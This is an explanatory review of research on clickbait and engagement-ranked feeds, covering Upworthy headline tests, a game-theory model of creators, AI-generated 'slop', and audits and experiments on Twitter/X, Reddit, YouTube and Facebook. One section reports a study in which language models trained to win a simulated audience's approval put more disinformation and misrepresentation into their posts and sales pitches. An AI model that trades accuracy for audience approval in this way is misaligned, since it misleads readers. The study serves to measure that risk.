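Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012, chose its headlines by testing them on readers. Editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for each story. The site then showed each visitor one of the most promising at random and compared how often people clicked on each. At its peak, Upworthy reached more people than the New York Times. Records of more than 32,000 of these tests are now public, so researchers can study what gets people to click without asking them what attracts them.

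### Which words win clicks

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, studied 22,743 of these tests and set out their hypotheses before they had access to the data. They removed tests that didn't compare different headlines, which left 12,448 tests covering 53,699 headlines. Upworthy had shown these headlines 205 million times, and readers had clicked 2.8 million times. The average click rate was 1.39%.

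In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise a rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Each test compared headlines for the same story, so the result doesn't simply mean that people prefer bad news.

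Individual headlines differed by much more than this. In a test of four headlines about a little girl and some cartoons, the best had a click rate of 1.10% and the worst 0.66%, although both contained a negative word.

An editor couldn't have noticed the effect of negative words in a single test. Detecting a 2.3% difference reliably would take about 2 million showings of each headline, and the average headline had about 3,800. But an editor who always picks the winner will publish slightly more negative headlines over the years without meaning to. Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, yet headlines with negative words did slightly better in its tests.

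Researchers found a flaw in the data after many studies had used them. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the records, reported that 22% of the tests probably hadn't properly randomised which headlines readers saw, most likely because of a technical fault between June 2013 and January 2014. When Robertson and colleagues left those tests out, their results were nearly identical. A second study, *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, also held up. It compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and likewise found that negative emotion words attracted clicks, as did longer headlines and the pronouns "I" and "she", while "we" reduced clicks.

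Words linked to sadness raised the click rate, words linked to fear lowered it, and words linked to anger had no detectable effect. Earlier research had found that anger and fear help posts to spread. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because clicking is private, whereas people share things partly to show others who they are. Negativity in general seems to increase both clicks and shares. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* provides the evidence on sharing and warns that the pattern could encourage journalists to write more negative articles.

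If this explanation is right, the most effective kind of bait depends on which actions a platform counts. A publisher who depends on clicks has a reason to write sad headlines, while someone posting on a platform that rewards replies and shares has a reason to write angry ones. The evidence on anger isn't settled, though, because a more exploratory analysis of the same headlines linked outrage to higher click rates.

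### When clickbait puts people off

Upworthy's later headlines got noticeably fewer clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new to readers, but the site's audience may also have changed.

Other evidence suggests that clickbait can put people off from the start. Vijaykumar's *The clickbait paradox* (2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, reports an online experiment in which 203 adults rated mock social media posts. Some posts were true and others false, with some of each written as clickbait. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, especially the clickbait ones. They also found the clickbait posts less truthful and less credible. This loss of trust was greater for true posts than for false ones, perhaps because the false posts had less credibility to lose.

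These findings contradict the Upworthy results less directly than they seem to. Upworthy mostly compared one clickbait headline with another, so its tests can't show how a plain headline would have done. In the newer experiment, participants answered questions about liking, commenting and sharing, which other people can see, rather than about clicking. They also had to judge whether posts were true, which may have made them warier than they would be while scrolling.

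Ratings also differ from clicks because a survey gives equal weight to everyone who answers, while a click count ignores everyone who scrolls past. Suppose 1,000 people see a plain headline and 10 click, while 1,000 others see a clickbait version and 15 click. The other 985 may find the clickbait version irritating and rate it poorly in a survey, but the publisher still gets 50% more clicks.

In Vijaykumar's experiment, clickbait reduced stated engagement mainly among participants who knew more about how the news media work, and those who knew less were more likely to find it credible. This difference matters more when ranking is personalised, because an engagement ranker could show clickbait mostly to people who know less about the media, and the publisher would hardly notice that it puts off those who know more.

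### A contest between two creators

A publisher can combine good work and clickbait in the same article. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this as a game in which creators divide their effort between quality, which is hard to produce and benefits users, and tricks such as clickbait, which are easy to produce and make the experience worse. Both increase engagement. The platform shows each user the post with the highest engagement, except that users refuse any post that would leave them worse off.

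One small case has two creators and users who all have the same tastes. Q is a post's quality, T is the amount of tricks in it, and c is the cost of one unit of tricks. A unit of quality costs 1, and c is always less than 1.

engagement = Q + T

cost to the creator = Q + c × T

benefit to the user = 1 + Q − T

A post made with no effort has a benefit of 1. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their post and nothing if it doesn't, but incurs the cost of making it either way.

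Suppose c is 0.1. One unit of tricks then costs the creator 0.1 and reduces the user's benefit to zero. Any more would drive the user away unless the creator also adds quality. A post with 1.5 units of tricks needs 0.5 units of quality, so it costs 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65.

If one creator always made that post, the other could win every time by adding slightly more of both ingredients. The game therefore has an equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing plans, only if both vary their posts unpredictably. In equilibrium, the post that costs 0.65 wins 65% of the time, and on average the creators spend everything they earn competing with each other.

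The formulas in the paper give the following rounded averages for the post that the user sees.

| How the platform ranks posts | Cost of a unit of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to the user | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.33 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 | 2.03 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 | 1.19 |
| At random | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
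| By quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

Under engagement ranking, higher-quality posts also contain more clickbait, because quality lets a creator add tricks without losing the user. Immorlica and colleagues prove this pattern for users with identical tastes, provided that tricks take some effort or money to produce. When users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, the pattern holds among the posts aimed at each kind of user but not necessarily across all posts.

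When tricks take more effort, users see lower-quality content. As c rises from 0 to 0.5, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put more of their effort into tricks and less into quality. The proof assumes identical users and simple formulas like the ones above. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would no longer need to work out which tricks succeed.

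But better quality doesn't make the user better off in this example. As tricks become harder to use, quality falls, but the amount of tricks falls more, so the user's benefit rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08. If publishing the formula made tricks easier to use, users would get better articles, with enough extra clickbait to cancel out the improvement. Platforms' penalties for clickbait make tricks harder to use, so they would lower quality here but still help users a little.

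Random selection gives users far more benefit than engagement ranking. Effort can't improve a creator's chances under random selection, so creators make none, and the user gets the full value of an effortless post. This advantage would disappear if an effortless post were worth nothing to users, because they would get zero benefit from either system. On a real platform, where many effortless posts are spam, a random draw could easily be worse than nothing. Immorlica and colleagues also construct cases in which engagement ranking beats random selection, using a version of the game based on watch time and two kinds of users with fairly similar tolerance for tricks.

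### When engagement ranking loses engagement

Engagement ranking does produce the most engagement in the table. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users have identical tastes, it always produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. When tastes differ, ranking by quality can produce more.

Suppose tricks take no effort and half of all users tolerate almost none. The other half tolerate some, but each unit of tricks lowers their benefit by 2. In equilibrium, each of two creators aims at the intolerant users half the time and at the tolerant users the other half. A quarter of the time, both aim at the tolerant users, and the intolerant users find nothing they will accept. Creators also put less effort into quality because they are competing for a smaller audience. Average engagement is about 0.41, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranks by quality.

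The general proof covers many user groups with carefully spaced levels of tolerance, but the paper's simulations suggest that two groups are enough. The result gives a company that cares only about engagement a reason to consider other ways of ranking. But platforms can't observe quality directly, so they would have to estimate it, for example by asking some users.

A short experiment inside a company could easily miss this loss, which appears only after creators have adapted. If engineers tried engagement ranking on a small group of users for two weeks, creators would have little reason to change what they made, and for any fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement by definition.

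The model also assumes that users can judge a post before they open it, so it does not cover plain deception. People who click on "This fruit reverses diabetes" for a cure cannot tell that the claim is false. The model does fit tricks that people recognise and put up with, such as a silly thumbnail on a good video.

### Angry tweets with many likes

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in survey data from Twitter. In the survey, 1,730 people answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feeds and the top ten in their chronological ones, and rated how angry each author seemed from 0 to 4. The researchers used anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality.

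Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For tweets that weren't about politics, it was 0.05 in the personalised feed and practically zero in the chronological one.

This is poor evidence for the theory, mainly because likes are a form of engagement. An angry tweet may get many likes because people on the author's side enjoy the anger, even if the author put no effort into it. The same correlation would then appear even if anger and quality were unrelated. A better test would use a separate measure of quality, such as expert ratings of accuracy.

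### Ranking as selection

Creators can adapt to a ranking formula without understanding it, because they can see which posts did well and make more like them. Those whose posts fail may give up. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this process. Researchers usually study whether a ranked feed changes its readers' beliefs. Clementson points out that people who post also learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read.

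Small advantages can add up through this kind of selection. Suppose 10% of headlines use a certain negative style, which gets 2.3% more clicks than the others, and publishers copy each style in proportion to its clicks. After one round of copying, the negative style makes up about 10.2% of headlines. After 36 rounds it makes up about 20%, even if no publisher notices its advantage. In reality the advantage might shrink as the style became common, as seems to have happened to Upworthy.

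Selection of this kind would be hard to detect in the usual experiments. If researchers give a few thousand people a chronological feed for three months, those people and the comparison group still see posts by the same authors, who have spent years learning what engagement ranking rewards. Such an experiment can measure the effect of reordering posts, but not the effect of ranking on what people write. Clementson argues that mixed findings about short-term persuasion are therefore compatible with serious risks to the overall supply of information.

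Clementson's article is a commentary that offers a way of thinking about the problem, and it doesn't measure how much the supply of content has changed. The Polish party that told Facebook it had made its posts more negative is an example of the process, but one case isn't enough to tell how common it is. A convincing test would have to change the ranking for a whole community, including the people who post, and track what they write over months.

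### When bait costs almost nothing to make

Generative AI has made it much cheaper to make videos for a feed, which can make it profitable to post videos that almost always fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one video in 1,000 catches on and earns $500 while the rest earn nothing, so the average video earns 50 cents. Someone who spends $20 worth of time on each video will lose money, but someone who can generate one for 10 cents makes an average profit of 40 cents and has a reason to post as many as the platform will accept.

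People call the result "AI slop", meaning low-quality material mass-produced with AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand the term, points out that creators may be drawn to making content that users despise if it might earn a payment from the platform or go viral.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos this year with AI tools that turn written instructions into clips. This includes many videos that never appear in a public feed. Each video uses about 100 watt-hours of electricity, including training and idle machines, which would cost about one cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

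Platforms mostly pay for attention regardless of how someone made the content. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) calls such rewards "source-blind". YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content, but says disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its ability to earn money. Such a policy is reasonable because AI can help make an excellent documentary, and penalising disclosure would encourage people to hide their use of AI. YouTube has separate rules against mass-produced and repetitive videos.

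Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI slop, according to Constantin's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (2026). That was about three times the rate on YouTube, as Southern's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (2026) also reported. Videos for children were the worst category. Kapwing found that people had made only three of 100 videos under the hashtag #cartoonkids, according to The News International's *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026).

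That last headline overstates the finding, which applies only to new accounts. TikTok has almost no information about the tastes of someone who has just joined, so the figure is weak evidence of what long-standing users see. Kapwing also decided for itself what counted as slop, and it benefits from the publicity that such a study brings.

A more careful count found less, although it measured something different and took place a year earlier. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) looked at search results because feeds depend so heavily on what each person has watched before. In June 2025 they checked by hand the top 30 results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland.

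About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. Accounts that specialise in mass-producing it had posted more than 80% of this material, and only about half of the material was labelled as AI-generated. Instagram's results contained far less, with just 13 such posts. These figures count all AI imagery, whatever its quality, so they don't measure slop. The bulk accounts post large amounts of material in the hope that some of it will spread, a strategy that Stanusch and colleagues compare to opening a combination lock by trying every number.

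AI-generated posts can also do better individually, at least among misinformation. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) studied misinformation posts and defined the viral ones as the top 1% each month by retweets, likes and replies. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts in the study, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral videos as among all videos. Real pictures with false captions were slightly less common among viral posts than among posts overall. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because accounts that use AI may also have more followers or choose more exciting subjects.

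The game between creators doesn't predict this flood of poor videos. In that model, making tricks easier raises quality. But the model assumes that each creator makes a single post and that the platform knows exactly how users will react to it. With AI, one person can post hundreds of videos, and the platform has to find out which ones people will accept by testing them on users, who are worse off for it.

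### Language models trained to win an audience

A creator can also use AI to learn what an audience rewards. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how learning this affects a language model's honesty. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write social media posts about real news articles. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read two posts about the same article and chose one.

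In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou kept the post that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. The second method also trained the model to predict what the audience would think of the posts. Neither method rewarded accuracy, although El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. They then used GPT-4o to check the posts for disinformation, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

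With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version about 57.5% of the time, when 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. This is a relative increase of 188.6%, as El and Zou report, but more than 95% of the posts still contained no disinformation. Some of the errors were small. One post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the number of deaths as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

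Llama's posts also became more popular after the same training, winning about 52.4% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, or to 6.64% with the simpler method. Both models encouraged unsafe behaviour in slightly more of their posts. In separate tests with sales pitches and election messages, the same kinds of training increased misrepresentation, populist language and disinformation in every comparison, by 6% to 57% in relative terms.

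The audience for the social media posts was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would reward the same changes. El and Zou checked one of the sales results with human readers, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The two models are also much weaker than current ones. A stronger model might write more engaging posts without getting facts wrong, or might become better at misleading people in ways a checker would miss.

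The Llama result counts against the claim that competing for attention always makes a model less honest. It fits better with the idea that the training neither rewards nor penalises honesty. The audience's choices rewarded features of the posts that happened to go with more disinformation in Qwen's writing and less in Llama's. Someone who deployed either model and looked only at its win rate would see an improvement.

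## What does engagement ranking amplify, compared with other feeds?

Researchers can measure what a ranking amplifies without seeing its code. In an audit, they collect two feeds for the same person at about the same time, one ordered by the platform's ranking and one by another rule, such as newest first. People or a language model then label every post, for example by how angry its author seems, and the researchers compare the feeds. If six of the top ten posts in the ranked feed are angry, but only four of the ten newest are, the ranking has amplified anger by 50% for that person relative to the chronological feed.

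What an audit can prove depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | The ranking changed the mix beyond the person's choice of accounts | Whether the person would have picked the same posts by hand |
| Posts the person says they want | The ranking departs from the person's considered wishes | Whether following those wishes would be good for the person or anyone else |
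| Videos the same person went on to watch | The recommendations pull towards or away from the person's habits | How far earlier recommendations formed those habits |
| A feed predicted from public counts of likes and views | Popularity alone doesn't explain what the platform showed | What does explain it |

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used public counts as one of its baselines to test whether popularity could account for a Republican skew in the videos that TikTok recommended to automated accounts.

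Audits usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, but the ranking has already influenced the chronological feed too. People find accounts to follow in the ranked feed, and authors write what they have learned will spread. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023 and found that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. Comparing the two feeds may therefore understate a ranking's effects over several years.

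### Ten tweets from the ranking and ten from the clock

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter from February 11 to 27, 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while an overlay hid them, so that nobody saw them before rating them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, shuffled together.

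The table shows how much higher the average rating was in the ranked feed. The unit is the standard deviation of ratings in the chronological feed. Participants answered the questions about partisanship and hostility only for political tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
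| Hostility towards the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Anger was already common in tweets from the accounts people had chosen to follow, and the ranking added to it.

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier, since companies test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers felt slightly happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier, sadder, more anxious and worse about the other political side. When GPT-4 labelled the tweets in place of the participants, the ranked feed was still rated angrier and more hostile.

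Participants wanted the political tweets that the ranking chose less than they wanted the newest political tweets. This is evidence against the explanation that the ranked feed is angrier than a chronological one because people prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

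The participants came from a site for paid tasks and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated every tweet, whereas someone scrolling would skip many.

### The same tweets, ranked by what readers wanted

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want to see them. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

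This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

Twitter's ranking showed people more tweets from their political opponents, whose share of political tweets was 11% in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked one. The share from the participant's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. A platform that ranked posts by stated preference might therefore calm its feed partly by showing people mostly views they already hold.

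Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where posts by friends of the user's own race made up a smaller share of the posts users said they wanted than of the posts they reacted to. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by considered choice and not only by reflex.

The echo-chamber effect may be smaller on a real platform. In this experiment, the new feed had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. People might welcome polite posts from the other side if there were any in the pool. In a variant of the new feed, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

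### Nineteen values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with what the users said they cared about. They collected the data in September and October 2024 and matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. The paper appeared in August 2026 and is the audit that X's former head of product responded to.

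Participants reported how much they cared about 19 values from an established psychological scale, including tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they had chosen. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how expressing each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in For You.

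This gives several orderings of the same 19 values. One ranks them by how much a person cares about them, and another by how much For You promotes or demotes them. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The values expressed by followed accounts correlated with people's own values at 0.30 on average, with no difference between the parties. The values that For You amplified had a correlation of −0.15. The next table gives the results by party, and for the posts that people liked, reposted or replied to in the following 24 hours.

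| Ordering compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by For You | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication gave a similar figure for amplification among Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one among Republicans (0.04). The evidence that For You worked against users' values is therefore much firmer for Democrats. In an article that Stuff republished, the researchers wrote that the misalignment was more than four times as large for Democrats. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is close to zero and changed sign in the replication.

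The table barely supports the claim in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that users engage more with content they disagree with. Only Democrats' replies fit the claim, and they fit it weakly. Likes and reposts clearly favoured posts that matched people's values. The study is therefore poor evidence that engagement in general signals disapproval.

Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. For You was most likely to amplify posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and it demoted posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature. If most participants ranked caring near the top, a feed that demoted it for everyone would produce a negative average correlation even if it had not adapted to any individual's arguments.

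The gap between the parties also has more than one possible cause. Across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to Republicans' values. Epstein told 404 Media that X may carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with, but declined to speculate further.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a related experiment in which people set up feeds around their own values. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in the engagement-ranked feeds.

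### How an argument trains the feed

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of the mismatch. Suppose someone who cares about protecting nature sees a politician's post mocking a climate law and writes an angry reply. X counts it like any other reply. For the next similar post, the model predicts a higher chance that this person will reply, say 3% instead of 1%. Under the August 2026 weights, this adds 0.10 points to the post's score, as much as raising the chance of a like by 20 percentage points. The person then sees more such posts and has more chances to argue.

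Whether this loop keeps growing depends on how many further replies each reply leads to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every angry reply brings five extra provocative posts and the person answers one in ten of them. The first reply then leads to half a reply on average, which leads to a quarter, and the total approaches two replies and ten extra posts. If the person instead answers one in four, each reply leads to 1.25 more, and the provocative posts multiply until they fill the feed or the person gets tired of arguing.

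Epstein and colleagues describe "runaway feedback loops", but they observed each person only briefly and didn't test the mechanism experimentally. Their data on personal engagement are also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. This evidence is enough to suggest an explanation but not to establish how strong the loop is.

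Nobody has published a comparable audit of the feed since X replaced its ranking model and introduced its reply bonus for mutual followers.

### What would rise on Reddit?

Reddit's news communities offer a different test because Reddit used to publish its ranking formula, which didn't use predictions of engagement. Posts rose with the logarithm of their net votes and sank with age, so a post needed ten times as many net votes to rank level with one 12.5 hours newer. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) used this formula and data from before 2018 to estimate what would happen if Reddit's largest politics community switched to engagement ranking.

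Moehring first measured how much a post's position affects the number of comments it gets. When two posts have almost equal scores, a few votes or minutes determine which one appears higher, so comparing their later comments is close to a randomized experiment. Moving from second place to first raised a post's comments by 43.6%.

Moehring then modelled which articles each user tended to comment on and simulated different orderings of the top 25 posts. Ordering posts to maximise each user's expected comments raised commenting by 22.8%. Users who already commented mostly on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, while those who commented more on less credible publishers saw even more of them. The ranking widened the gap between users, which a platform-wide average could hide.

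Comments became only slightly more negative for the average user, so the simulation isn't evidence that engagement ranking would have made the whole community much angrier. It covers only frequent commenters and posts that were already popular under Reddit's formula.

Moehring also estimated how much favouring credible publishers would reduce comments. An order that produced 2.0% fewer comments than the engagement-maximising one raised the share going to credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points for the average user. Favouring credibility as strongly as possible reduced comments by 5.0%. Both orders would still have produced many more comments than Reddit's actual one.

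A later audit, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), looked at r/popular, a feed of posts from across Reddit. A post with twice as many comments as another had about 92% higher odds of staying in the top 50. Posts with a larger share of undesired comments, such as antisocial ones, were also more likely to stay, though this effect was comparatively small. The audit couldn't determine whether the ranking favoured antisocial discussion or whether such discussion simply accompanies popular posts.

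### When likes and shares outweigh clicks

These audits show a ranking at one moment. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, use a mathematical model to study how ranking and behaviour affect each other over time. People in the model want to learn about something unknown, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each starts with an imperfect impression of the answer and chooses among news items that are also imperfect. The platform ranks the items by popularity:

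popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, a share or a similar endorsement, and η (eta) is its weight. The model assumes that people click more on items near the top and on items that seem to support their side. It also assumes that they highlight only items close to their own view, and that people with extreme views highlight more often.

Suppose a ranking counts each highlight as η clicks. A balanced article has 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and an extreme one has 80 clicks and 20 highlights. The balanced article leads by 100 to 80 when η is 0, the two tie when η is 4/3, and the extreme one leads by 120 to 110 when η is 2. The leading article is then more visible to the next readers, so it gets more clicks and highlights and extends its lead.

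Germano and colleagues prove that raising η increases engagement but also makes what people read more polarised and, on average, further from the truth. They call this "crowding-out the truth". Personalised ranking, which gives more weight to the behaviour of like-minded users, increases polarisation further but has little effect on accuracy. They propose taxing each highlight to make a high η less profitable for the platform.

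The result about truth depends on the model's assumption that news items scatter around the correct answer, which makes the most extreme items the least accurate. This assumption fits some questions, such as the size of a vaccine's benefits, better than others. When most early reports are wrong in the same direction, the outlier may be accurate.

Facebook's 2018 decision to give more points to comments, shares and reactions is a real example of raising η. In surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues found that political views then became more extreme among people who relied on the internet for political information than among those who didn't. Other changes that mainly affected internet users in those years could have contributed.

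### Do audiences seek this content out themselves?

Feeds may instead be angry and partisan because people look for such content and the ranking merely delivers it. On YouTube, for instance, people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. If this explanation is right, changing the ranking would do little to make feeds less angry or partisan.

Testing this explanation means comparing what people watch with what they would have watched if they had followed only the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this with viewing histories of American desktop users from October 2021 to December 2022. They chose 125 histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with a lot of far-right news. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full sample.

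For each history, four automated accounts, or bots, watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always picked the top video in the sidebar, another picked a random one from the first 30 in the sidebar, and the last picked a random one from the first 15 on the homepage.

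On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The recommendations also didn't become more extreme over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations virtually disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the homepage, especially after a longer history.

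Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences have mostly determined what they watch on YouTube, at least since the company changed its recommendations in 2019. This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations steadily lead ordinary viewers towards extremism, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

The real people's viewing histories don't purely reflect their preferences, because YouTube had already been recommending videos to them. The bots also chose mechanically. A sidebar with 3 extreme videos out of 30 is moderate on average, and a bot choosing at random picks an extreme one 10% of the time, but a viewer who wants one can find it every time. The study gave all videos from a channel the same partisan score, so it can't show whether YouTube favoured angrier videos or more misleading titles.

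*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) also used bots, but its results were less favourable to YouTube. It gave 100,000 automated accounts artificial political leanings, and YouTube recommended videos that matched them. The recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme as the bots followed them, but a growing share came from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. Bots can show what YouTube recommends, but not whether a real person would have watched something better without the recommendations.

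Audience demand explains the YouTube results better than the Twitter results, because people on Twitter preferred the political tweets that the ranking left out to the ones it selected. But the studies also used different baselines. A feed can be milder than what a committed partisan would watch next and still be angrier than the newest posts from the accounts that person follows. None of these studies made both comparisons on the same platform.

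## What harm to people and politics has been shown?

The case that engagement ranking harms society depends on three claims: the ranking changes what people see, what they see changes them, and those changes matter for the country as a whole. The audits of Twitter and X provide good evidence for the first claim on those platforms. Researchers have tested the second by altering people's feeds and surveying them afterwards, with mixed results. There is very little direct evidence for the third, since nobody can randomly assign whole countries to different feeds.

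Much of the best-known evidence on wellbeing comes from people who stopped using a platform altogether. Someone who leaves Facebook gives up its ranking along with birthday photos, advertisements and arguments with relatives, so these studies can't show how much the ranking affected wellbeing.

### Three experiments with people's feeds

Research on politics has focused on "affective polarisation", the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50.

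During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months, while others kept the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The newest-first group spent less time on Facebook and saw almost 50% less uncivil content there, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Guess and colleagues nonetheless found no significant difference in affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

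Because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues could run an experiment without the company's help. They paid people to stay on a feed assigned at random. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

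Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed which posts people saw in X's ranked feed (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024 preprint; published in Science in 2025). A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to other participants' feeds.

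| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and date | Facebook and Instagram, autumn 2020 | X, summer 2023 | X, summer 2024 |
| Participants | American adults who accepted an invitation in their feeds | 4,965 active American users | 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans |
| Length of the change | 3 months | 7 weeks | 7 days |
| What changed | Ranked feed to newest first | Ranked feed on or off | Hostile political posts moved up or down |
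| Political result | No significant change in attitudes | More conservative views when the ranking came on, no significant change when it went off | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |

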